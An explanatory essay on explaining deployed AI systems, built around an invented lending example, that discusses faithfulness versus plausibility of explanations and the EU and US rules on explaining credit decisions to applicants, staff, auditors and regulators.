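# Explaining how a deployed AI system works, and the limits for auditors

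## What it means to explain a deployed AI system

Explaining an AI system means describing how it works or why it produced a particular result. Engineers have worked on this since the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s, and the field is now called explainable AI, or XAI. Machine learning made the problem much harder. Instead of programmers writing the rules, as in older software, developers choose the kind of model, the learning procedure and the data, and an automatic process then sets the model's internal numbers, called parameters. Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that machine learning is powerful because this process finds solutions that programmers would probably have missed. The same process is why the people who built a model often cannot explain how it solves the problem.

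A model is the trained component that turns inputs into a score, a label or text. A deployed system consists of one or more models plus the data feed, instructions, cut-offs, filters, tools and human reviewers that help produce an outcome. Most of the research is about explaining models, but customers, managers and auditors mostly ask about systems.

### A lender and six questions

In an invented example, an applicant fills in a lender's loan form, and a data feed from a credit bureau adds the applicant's debts and payment history. A scoring model, a third-party system the lender bought from a vendor, turns this information into a risk score. If the score is above a cut-off chosen by the lender's managers, the lender refuses the application and a language model drafts the letter. A human reviewer looks over the file and the letter and can overturn the refusal, but rarely does.

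The applicant writes back to ask how the system works. That could mean any of these:

1. What is the system for, and what is it made of? The answer is a purpose and a list of parts, with who runs each. This sounds trivial, but sometimes a questioner needs nothing more. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles and other arthropods. A user asks why it did not label an eight-legged creature an octopus, and the correct reply is that the program only sorts arthropods.
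2. How does it behave overall? An account that covers all the cases a system handles is a global explanation. For the lender it might be that refusals climb steeply once debts pass half of yearly income.
3. Why did it give this output? An account of one particular result is a local explanation. This is usually what the applicant wants.
4. What happens inside the model? Zednik describes an experiment by Hupkes and colleagues on networks that work out sums with nested brackets, such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). A network could finish each bracket before moving outwards, or it could keep a running total and flip the signs as it goes. Just after the 3, the first strategy calls for an intermediate value of −1 and the second for 6. The researchers trained a second network to read such values out of the first one's internal activity, and the readings fitted the running total better.
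5. How did training make it so? Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, recounts the case of a model that rated pneumonia patients as less likely to die if they also had asthma. The pattern was real: hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. Nobody could learn that by looking at the model alone.
6. Was the decision justified? This asks for reasons why the refusal was right or lawful.

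A good answer to one of these can leave the others unanswered. Suppose the bureau's feed still lists a debt that the applicant paid off in March. The local explanation, that the listed debt pushed the score over the cut-off, is correct, and the model did not malfunction. The refusal is still unjustified because the applicant no longer owes the debt.

Justification causes the most confusion, since in ordinary speech "explain yourself" asks for both. Miller separates them: a justification gives grounds for thinking a decision good, and need not describe how anyone or anything reached it. A lender could therefore defend a refusal on grounds that had no part in producing it. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that this would short-change the applicant. If the lender gives low income as the reason, then low income had better be what drove the decision,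 or the lender has not respected the applicant's claim to an explanation. On this view the two are different things, but a lender that owes somebody a justification needs a true explanation first. (Whether the law agrees depends on the country and the kind of decision.)

### Why knowing every parameter is not enough

Suppose the vendor hands over all the code and every parameter, and the scoring model is a neural network, a large collection of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the signals it receives by weights, adds up the products and, if the sum passes a threshold, sends a signal on. Anyone can check a single unit's arithmetic by hand. Fleisher observes that the developers of such networks know how the units work, how they connect and which procedure set the weights, but in some sense still do not know why the network does what it does or why it is reliable.

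These systems are hard to explain partly because of their size. The largest networks already had hundreds of billions of connections when Fleisher wrote. Their parameters also interact, and Zednik notes that there is often no way to tell in advance whether changing one will transform the model's behaviour or make no visible difference. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, considers the proposal that a person could, in principle, slow the computation down and follow it step by step. For a long enough program, this would take more than a lifetime, and even someone who finished would have a record of every step without knowing how the steps combine or how much each one contributed to the result. Ananny and Crawford (2016), in *Seeing without knowing*, find a similar mistake in public debate, where people sometimes assume that if they can see a system, they can know how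 it works and govern it.

*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, by Páez, argues that the builders of explanation methods have no well-defined goal until someone settles what counts as understanding. A common answer is that understanding is the ability to do certain things. In Fleisher's version, people understand why something happened if they accept an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns, and they can use that information. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) also define understanding through human abilities in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*.

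This standard is useful because someone can check whether it is met. The lender's reviewer understands the refusal to some degree if he can tell roughly what would have happened had the applicant owed half as much, and can pick out the next file in which he should doubt the score. He does not need the model's weights for this. A reviewer who finds a bar chart convincing but can do neither only feels that he understands, and Fleisher reports broad agreement among philosophers that this feeling is different from understanding.

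### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches what the model (or the whole system) did. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to the reader.

The lender's letter can easily be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the language model receives the application form and the word "refused", and nothing from the scoring model. Its draft will probably mention an income too low for the sum requested, because refusal letters tend to read that way. The applicant is convinced. Meanwhile the thing that actually pushed the score over the cut-off was four credit accounts opened in the spring. Jacovi and Goldberg describe just this kind of arrangement, in which a separate text generator, trained on explanations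 that people wrote, supplies the reasons for another model's decisions. Such training makes the text resemble human explanations and guarantees nothing about its truth. (A language model's stated reasoning, the text in which it sets out steps towards its own answer, raises a similar doubt.)

An explanation can also seem absurd and still be correct. Fleisher retells a well-known case in which a classifier distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. An explanation method showed that the classifier was relying on snow in the background, which is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf but vital information for anyone planning to rely on the classifier. Similarly, the lender's data feed might sometimes omit the employer's postcode, and the model might have learned to score blanks as risky. A letter that gave the blank field as the reason would be correct, even though it would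 look like a clerical error.

People cannot tell the two properties apart by reading the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Checking whether users make better decisions with explanations than without does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of a text, choosing random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights explained how the model worked.

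Whether an explanation is faithful matters most when someone acts on the belief that it is. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with plausible reasons that are not the model's actual reasons. They suggest this may be the worst case, which seems right, because an obviously bad explanation would at least have put the judge on guard.

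They propose asking how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and which region of inputs, rather than requiring perfect faithfulness. An explanation shorter than the model loses information, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and a determined critic will find them. The lender might find that its explanations match the scoring model closely for salaried applicants but poorly for the self-employed, which would be much more useful than a certificate that the method "is faithful".

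### Why this and not that?

Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out what people want when they ask for an explanation. The central finding is that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the alternative unspoken. Miller calls the event the fact and the alternative the foil. For example, "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning.

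Try it on the lender. "Why did you refuse me?" has at least three foils, and they lead to different parts of the system:

- Rather than approve me? Because of the debts, and with smaller ones the score would have stayed under the cut-off. A counterfactual explanation, a statement of which change to the inputs would have changed the outcome, fits this foil well.
- When you approved my brother, who earns the same? Here the answer lies in the difference between two files, perhaps the four new accounts.
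- When you approved me last year? The applicant's file may not have changed at all. The managers tightened the cut-off in January, and no explanation of the scoring model, however faithful, would bring that to light.

The contrast also makes answers shorter. To explain why a picture counts as a spider and not a beetle, it is enough to mention eight legs instead of six, without describing the eyes or wings. Miller concludes that an explanation has to select the causes that matter to the listener rather than list every cause.

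Miller's account is weak on how explanations are selected. Miller accepts that if the aim is to win a person's trust, a less likely explanation that convinces may sometimes serve better than a truer one that does not. Such an explanation is plausible but not faithful, and a lender facing an angry applicant has a strong motive to give one. Miller's account is a good guide to the form an explanation should take, but it doesn't help an auditor determine whether the explanation is true.

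### Rule, code and run

In an account meant for people with technical skill, Creel divides transparency into three types. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm, or high-level rule, a program follows. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on a particular run, with the hardware and data used.

Everyone at the lender knows its simple cut-off rule, which is to refuse applicants whose score is too high. Fewer people know what the code does with an applicant exactly on the line, or what score it uses when the bureau's feed fails to respond. Even someone who knew both would not know from this that the feed returned last year's record on the night in question. Creel's own examples are from science. Cosmologists ran the same calculation through two standard software packages and found coding errors that the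 field had not known about. Cosmic rays flip bits in the detectors of balloon-borne telescopes, and reading the algorithm will not reveal those errors.

Having one of the three does not guarantee the others. For learned models, Creel also distinguishes the algorithm that does the learning from the decision procedure it produces. This distinction matters to buyers of AI because a vendor's account of how it trains its models covers only the learning algorithm.

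Creel deliberately leaves out secrecy and readers' lack of technical skill, which both matter a great deal for the lender. Fleisher, following earlier work by Jenna Burrell, lists three sources of opacity: owners who keep a system secret, people who lack the technical knowledge, and complexity that even the developers can't understand. The purchased scoring model has all three, and clever analysis helps mainly with the last.

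### Whose question is it?

Zednik starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, on which a system is opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not know all the elements relevant to explaining it. Whether the scoring model is opaque therefore depends on whom we mean, for example the applicant or the vendor's engineer. Zednik's running example is also a loan risk system. The framework matches roles around the system with four questions, adapted from David Marr's work on explaining vision. The "what" question is about which inputs produce which outputs, and the "why" question is about what those inputs and outputs correspond to in the world. The "how" question covers the steps in between, and the "where" question covers the hardware.

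| Role | At the lender | Question | An answer that would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Clerk who enters the form | What? | The format for the date of birth, and which output to pass on |
| Executor | Human reviewer | Why? | A score of 0.794 means a fairly high risk of default |
| Decision-subject | Applicant | Why? | Which facts about their finances led to the refusal |
| Data-subject | Past borrower in the training data | Why? | Which of their personal details the data contain |
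| Examiner | Auditor or regulator | Why? | Whether the model links a foreign birthplace with risk |
| Creator | Vendor's engineers | How? Where? | Which internal categories carry the decision, and what it runs on |

Zednik seems right that what counts as an explanation depends on who is asking, and accepting this avoids a lot of pointless argument. The assignment of questions to roles is less convincing. An auditor who finds that the model penalises foreign birthplaces will next want to know how it does so, because deleting the birthplace field achieves little if the model can reconstruct it from other fields. Zednik does allow that people in different roles can share some questions. For example, applicants and examiners may both care where a company stores and processes data.

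Zednik's framework is also hard to apply to the lender because it defines roles in relation to a single computing system. The lender's managers created the cut-off, only use the scoring model, and depend on the bureau for the feed, so they have different roles for different parts. Somebody would have to fill in the table once for each part, and the creators of some parts are outside the company.

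### "Interpretable" in what sense?

Vendors often describe their models as interpretable. Lipton argues that the word names several properties, and that a model can have one without the others. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, decomposable if each input and parameter has an intuitive meaning, and algorithmically transparent if there are proofs about its training procedure, for instance that it always arrives at the same solution. Post-hoc explanations, which people compute after the fact for a model they cannot read directly, are separate from these properties.

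Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, used logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted inputs, and cited interpretability as a motive. That is reasonable for a model with a dozen inputs. With thousands of engineered inputs, nobody can do the calculation in their head, and a compact neural network might be easier to follow. Individual weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. Jacovi and Goldberg add that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" has to be tested like any other.

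Fleisher thinks one definition can settle the vocabulary, under which a model is interpretable for a person if that person can understand it well enough. This makes the term clearer, but "well enough" depends on what the person must be able to do, which brings back the variety of meanings Lipton described. When the word "interpretable" appears in a sales brochure, the lender's best response is to ask who can understand the model, and well enough to do what.

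### Can a false account explain?

Many post-hoc explanations are, strictly speaking, false. LIME, a widely used method, makes many copies of the refused application, changing inputs such as income and debt. It runs each copy through the scoring model, then fits a weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in this sum indicate which inputs mattered most. This is a feature attribution, an explanation that divides an output among the inputs. (SHAP, the main alternative, divides it by a rule from game theory.) But the scoring model does not compute a weighted sum, and on some copies LIME's sum gives a different result from the model.

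Critics therefore call such explanations rationalisations. Fleisher accepts both facts but rejects the conclusion. Scientists simplify on purpose to bring out the pattern that matters. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as if they never interacted. Although they do, students who learn the law still understand something real about pressure, volume and temperature.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood alone is no objection, and then asks when a simplification has earned its place. The London Tube map bends the tunnels into neat lines and serves passengers very well. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM modelled nitrogen pollution and, to save computation, let nitrogen from roads spread only five kilometres while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The effect was to shift blame from motorways to farms, and the simplification had to go. One standard that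 Sullivan draws from the philosophy of science is that an explainer may distort only what makes no difference to the result. As a test for explanations, it reads:

b(X − Y) = b(X), for every set Y of inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant.

Here b is the model's decision and X is the full set of inputs. If the letter names debt and recent accounts, then removing any or all of the other inputs should not change the refusal. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied exactly this test. Jacovi and Goldberg describe similar erasure tests, in which researchers delete the supposedly unimportant parts of an input and check whether the decision changes. The indirect evidence is not encouraging. In one comparison that Sullivan cites, the best method only approached 85% agreement with the model it was explaining. Other researchers built models for which LIME and SHAP failed to identify the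 most important input.

Counterfactual explanations come straight from the model, which makes them look safer, but somebody still has to choose which to report, because many different changes would usually have reversed a refusal. The change that is easiest for the applicant to make may not involve the factor that counted most against them.

Fleisher is right in principle, and Sullivan is right that each explanation still has to pass in practice. Whether it does depends partly on what its readers know. The gas law works partly because the people who use it know where it is inaccurate, while an applicant given a list of two factors doesn't know what the list omits. If the list omits the stale feed and the tightened cut-off, it has the same effect on the applicant as the nitrogen model had on the farmers, because it attributes the whole refusal to the applicant's finances.

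## What different audiences need and what the rules require

The refused applicant gets a letter. The lender also has to explain its system to the reviewer who looks over the files, the managers who set the cut-off, auditors, regulators and the engineers who maintain the model, and the applicant's letter would be of little use to any of them. Laws and official guidance set out what some of these people can demand. They are good evidence of what an organisation must explain and to whom, but they don't show that anyone can produce the explanation, because a legislature can require a true explanation of a model even when its own developers couldn't give one.

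| Audience | What they must be able to do | Usual form | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Correct the data, contest the refusal, decide what to change | Reason notice, or reply to a request for access | Minor factors, the history of the cut-off, any means of checking the reasons |
| Reviewer and other staff | Interpret a score, know when to doubt it, overrule it | Instructions for use | Why this applicant scored as they did |
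| Senior managers | Decide whether to use the system and answer for it | List of models in use, summary reports | Single cases and most technical detail |
| Validators and internal auditors | Challenge the model, check that controls work | Validation report, audit report | Often the vendor's code and data |
| External auditors and regulators | Test the organisation's claims, enforce the law | Technical documentation, logs | Whatever nobody recorded |
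| Developers | Find and repair faults | Development records, test results, feature attributions | What the customer does with the score |

### The applicant in Europe

In the European Union the applicant's main rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for instance where the automation is necessary for a contract, but even then the person can ask for a human to step in, put their side and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, mainly to make clear that a company can use the contract exception even where a human could have taken the decision.)

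These rules probably still apply to the lender even though a human reviewer sees every file. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, describes a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. A reviewer who rarely overturns a refusal is drawing very strongly on the score.

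The most important ruling on explanations, case C-203/22, followed on 27 February 2025. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), by the Court of Justice of the European Union, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the agency had not given the customer meaningful information about the logic involved. The court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to disclose in practice.

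According to the full judgment, available in the legal database BAILII, the agency had told the customer that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had disclosed a score suggesting that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court said, however, that the agency's actual profiling had rated her as not creditworthy, even for €10 a month.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the customer should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert thought the customer should also see a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated under the same rule, so she could check what the agency told her.

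The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that the company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is sufficiently concise and intelligible. For profiling, the Court suggested that it might be enough to state the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation or close to one. The company must provide an explanation even if the system is complex.

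Companies can keep the formula to themselves, but they must explain the process they "actually applied", not give a tidy account of one they didn't use. The Court held that if the two results did differ as alleged, the agency had to explain the difference.

Austrian law had denied people access, as a general rule, when it would compromise a business secret. The Court rejected any such blanket rule. A company that thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's protected data must give the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see.

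This is a sensible compromise, but the applicant must still trust much of what the company says. The Vienna court had worried that any company could supply a false explanation if people could not check it. The Court of Justice confirmed that people can check whether the data held about them are correct, which would help the applicant whose credit file still lists a debt paid off in March. It gave them no general right to see the formula or other people's scores. Someone given a short, clear but false explanation may therefore be unable to tell that it is false, unless the company makes an error as obvious as the one alleged here.

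The ruling also bears on an older disagreement about whether a global explanation is enough. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, reports that the Amsterdam court of appeal required companies to disclose only the overall weights of the factors, while the Advocate General in the SCHUFA case also wanted the reasons for the particular result. The difference matters because a model might give income half the weight overall and still refuse one applicant mainly for their credit history. The 2025 ruling requires companies to explain how they used a person's data to reach a specific result, so overall weights alone seem unlikely to suffice.

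### Newer European rules, and a postponement

Since 20 November 2026 a more specific rule has covered consumer loans. Under Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, a consumer can obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the creditworthiness assessment whenever it involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation includes the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. Górski points out that "involves" is a broader condition than the GDPR's "solely". A lender would still have to give the explanation even if a human reviewer properly considered every file.

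Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, creates a separate right to an explanation. It applies when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who considers that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". For our lender's applicant, the explanation would cover the cut-off and the reviewer as well as the model.

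Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive displaces Article 86 here, because the article's third paragraph limits the right to situations that other EU law does not already cover. This seems right for an ordinary consumer loan. It is less clear for a sole trader who borrows for a business, since the Directive protects only consumers.

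The Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Anyone who wants to rely on these duties therefore has to check which date applies. The GDPR rights do not depend on that timetable.

### The applicant in the United States

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must notify the applicant, whatever technology it used to make the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, normally requires this notice within 30 days of the lender receiving a complete application. The notice, called an adverse-action notice, must either give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them.

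Under the regulation, a lender must do more than cite its internal standards or tell the applicant that they failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, and a lender using a scoring system must name factors that the system actually scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant would not understand how it relates to creditworthiness. The letter would therefore have to mention the blank postcode field from the earlier example, even if it looked like a clerical detail.

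An adverse-action notice is thus supposed to be faithful, although it is also very short. The commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Somebody who reads "length of employment" learns which fact mattered, but not whether six more months in the job would have changed anything. The notice also has no natural place for the cut-off that the managers tightened in January. (How a lender gets from a score to a list of reasons is a matter of arithmetic, with its own difficulties.)

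The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to AI in two circulars. Circular 2022-03 took the position that a lender cannot use an algorithm so complex that the lender is unable to give specific reasons for its decisions. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders against ticking the nearest item on the bureau's sample form when the real reason was something else.

The CFPB has withdrawn both circulars. It withdrew 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the 2022 circular, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 one.

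The bureau withdrew its reading of the regulation but left the regulation in place, so the withdrawal does not allow American lenders to blame the algorithm. The National Consumer Law Center's summary, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), adds that the bureau did not question the content or conclusions of any of the documents in its notice. It withdrew them largely because it had adopted a policy of not issuing guidance, and it left open the possibility of reinstating some. Lenders have lost an official statement of how the rule applies to complex models, which applicants could also usefully quote.

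Other rights depend on where the data came from. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives the example of a lender that looks at a borrower's rental history. If the record came from a consumer reporting agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency, and the borrower can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. If the landlord supplied it directly, the borrower has to ask what the information was. PYMNTS also reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A notice that gives "rental history" as the reason could be accurate without alerting anyone to that risk.

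Colorado will go further on data from 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) explains that banks there will have to disclose clearly that they use AI in decisions affecting customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny a loan or an account, and give them a way to correct inaccuracies. This could help the applicant with the stale debt more than any analysis of the model, but it would do little for the applicant rejected under the tighter cut-off, since all the data about them were right.

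### Staff who use the system

The reviewer needs to know what a score means, for which applicants the model is unreliable, and when to overrule it. This information usually comes in instructions for use, which Article 13 of the AI Act makes compulsory for high-risk systems. The provider must also design such a system so that the organisation using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, its input data and human oversight arrangements. Where appropriate, they must also describe its performance for particular groups.

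Article 13 requires the provider to describe the system's technical capabilities for explaining its output "where applicable", which allows a system to have none. It does not require an explanation of each output. Górski also stresses that the article governs the relationship between the provider and the organisation that uses the system. An applicant can't invoke it to obtain the manual.

Article 14, on human oversight, comes closer to testing the reviewer. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on that output, and disregard or reverse it. If the vendor's instructions state that the model is less accurate for self-employed applicants, the reviewer knows which files deserve more attention, but not whether this baker's score is wrong. To judge that, he needs a local explanation, or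 at least the file and enough time to read it.

The vendor's instructions also cover only the vendor's product. They can include a warning that the model was built on complete credit records, but only the lender can document that the bureau's feed sometimes fails at night and that the lender then reuses last year's record.

### Managers, and the end of SR 11-7

Managers need less detail about the model and more about the rest of the system. They decide whether to buy the system, where to set the cut-off and how much human review to pay for, and they are accountable for the results. A list of models in use, each with its purpose, owner, limits and recent problems, is more useful to them than a feature attribution for one refusal.

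SR 11-7, a 2011 supervisory letter, was the main American text on how banks should manage such models until 17 April 2026, when the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, replaced it. The Fed issued the new guidance jointly with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC's version, *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), also rescinded a 1997 text on how examiners should review credit-scoring models.

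The new guidance keeps much of the old approach, including "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by experts who have enough independence and standing to get things changed. But it is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it contains no enforceable standards: "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. A compliance officer who cites SR 26-2 as a requirement to explain a model is overstating what it requires.

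The guidance covers complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories, including AI models that are neither generative nor agentic (agentic systems take actions as well as producing outputs). It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules not based on such theories, as well as generative and agentic AI, which it treats as too new and fast-changing. For our lender, it clearly covers the scoring model, probably excludes a cut-off that the managers picked by judgement, and certainly excludes the language model that drafts the letters. A bank could therefore follow the guidance closely without examining the cut-off or the language model, though both help determine what an applicant reads. The agencies do expect a bank's wider risk management to deal with whatever the guidance excludes.

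The OCC (2026) has since turned to part of this gap. The framework it published for its examiners in November 2026 is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems, which the government now officially calls "Super Intelligence". It has sixteen components, including human oversight, testing, vendor risk, and documentation and auditability. It ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure rather than to technical sophistication, so a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may deserve more attention than an advanced model that only drafts internal text. By that standard, the lender's letter-writer deserves more attention than an internal drafting tool, because its drafts go out to people who act on them.

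Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability among the factors a bank may weigh when classifying a use of AI, along with others such as reversibility and customer impact. It notes that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach. Internal reports may cover important uses, their owners, incidents, exceptions to controls and compensation for customers. The law firm stresses that none of this creates requirements for banks. The framework still gives managers a fair idea of what an examiner might ask.

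### Auditors and validators

Bank guidance separates two jobs that people often call "audit". A validator examines the model, while an internal auditor examines whether the organisation manages its models properly. Under SR 26-2, the auditor would check that the validation was rigorous and that staff followed the policies, but would generally not repeat the validation.

The Federal Reserve describes three parts of model validation. The first checks whether the design is sound, including the choice of data, assumptions and method. The second compares the model's outputs with what happened later, such as whether borrowers with high risk scores defaulted more often. The third monitors the model over time, because a model that worked last year may fail when customers or markets change.

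Explanation plays a smaller part in the first of these than one might expect. Where examining the theory behind a model is impractical, the guidance accepts that "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models may be more practical. This is realistic about complex models, but it means that a validator can approve a model that predicts well and roughly agrees with another model, without knowing why it refuses particular people. The resulting report would support a claim that the scores are accurate, but somebody would have to test separately whether the reasons in the refusal letters are true.

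Bought models make the work harder because vendors may withhold code, data or methods. The Federal Reserve acknowledges this but holds that the principles still apply. The bank should understand the design, development data and performance of what it buys, and keep comparing the outputs with real outcomes. Our lender can make that comparison without the vendor's help, because it knows who repaid. Its understanding of the model depends on what the vendor is willing to disclose, so it should negotiate disclosure before signing.

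External auditors need a record they can check. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. A good log for a refused application would include the record the bureau's feed returned, the model version, the score, that day's cut-off, and whether the reviewer changed anything. This is close to what Creel calls run transparency. Such a log would immediately expose the reused record and the January change. However, the Act does not list those fields for credit scoring, and a log designed by the vendor may omit the cut-off and any changes by the reviewer. A log also does not explain why the model produced that score from those inputs.

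### Regulators and developers

Regulators want to know whether the organisation obeys the law, across many cases as well as in a single complaint. The AI Act provides for technical documentation that describes, among other things, the system's general logic, its main design choices and what it is meant to optimise. Górski notes that authorities can also obtain the source code in some circumstances, but doubts that it would help an applicant. That doubt seems right. A three-line reason notice would be of little use to a regulator who suspects that the model penalises foreign birthplaces, because checking this means comparing results for thousands of people.

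US state bank regulators have begun to standardise their questions about AI. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. A common list of questions especially helps smaller banks, because they are below the size at which the federal guidance is most relevant. But it can also produce files with an answer to every question and little evidence for those answers.

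Developers have a different use for explanations: they want to find out what is wrong with the model and fix it. They need test results, records of the training data and detailed information about individual errors, and they can put up with an imperfect feature attribution as long as it sometimes leads them to a bug. Górski argues that explanation methods grew out of developers' needs and still mostly serve them, and cites research in which banks used interpretability mainly to improve their models. The developer's blind spot is the organisation around the model. The vendor's engineers may never learn that the lender tightened the cut-off, or that it now scores small-business loans with a model built for car loans. (SR 26-2 advises extra analysis before anyone extends a model to a new purpose, which presupposes that somebody notices.)

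### Three official definitions

Official bodies have tried to set out what an explanation is without tying it to one audience, and they disagree in a revealing way. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), with the Alan Turing Institute, distinguished six types in *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020):

- Rationale: the reasons that led to the decision, in accessible language.
- Responsibility: who developed and runs the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
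- Data: which data went into the decision, and how.
- Fairness: what the organisation did to keep decisions unbiased, and whether it treated this person equitably.
- Safety and performance: what it did to make the system accurate, reliable and secure.
- Impact: how it considered and monitors the effects on people and society.

Only the rationale and data explanations are mainly about how an outcome came about. The other four are largely about whether the organisation behaved responsibly, and most of what they contain is justification in the sense used here. That suits the ICO's purpose, which was to help organisations answer the people they make decisions about, and the list is a useful reminder that an applicant may simply want to know whom to ring. But an organisation could write six fluent answers without checking whether the rationale was what drove the decision. (The UK has since rewritten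 its law on automated decisions, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so the guidance is no longer a reliable account of the legal position.)

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is more careful about truth in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (IR 8312, 2021). Under its principles, a system should (1) supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, (2) make them understandable to its intended readers, (3) ensure they correctly reflect how it produced the output, which is in effect faithfulness, and (4) operate only within the conditions it was designed for and with enough confidence in its output. NIST notes that a system can meet the first principle without meeting the others, so its reasons may be false, or true but unintelligible. The fourth principle is easy to overlook, though a warning that the model has seen few applicants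 like this one might be the most useful information the lender's reviewer gets.

The Financial Stability Institute (FSI), part of the Bank for International Settlements, addresses the case where nobody can meet NIST's third principle very well. *Managing explanations*, its 2025 paper for financial regulators, says that existing guidance on models rarely mentions explainability explicitly, though its requirements often assume it. The paper describes popular explanation methods as sometimes inaccurate or unstable. It proposes that regulators might accept a less explainable model that performs better, provided the bank assesses the risks and adds safeguards. For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, the safeguards could include limits on where the bank uses the models or a floor on their results.

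The FSI's trade-off is reasonable for capital models, because the regulator can check performance over time and the floor limits the damage. It works badly for a refused applicant, because neither a floor nor good average performance makes up for a false reason in their letter, and the model's results for other people don't help them contest the decision. The trade-off and the Court of Justice's "actually applied" standard can both be right, since the Court was concerned with individual decisions rather than a whole portfolio. A lender that uses the same model to calculate capital and to decide applications has to meet the stricter standard for its letters.

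### Do applicants need a justification instead?

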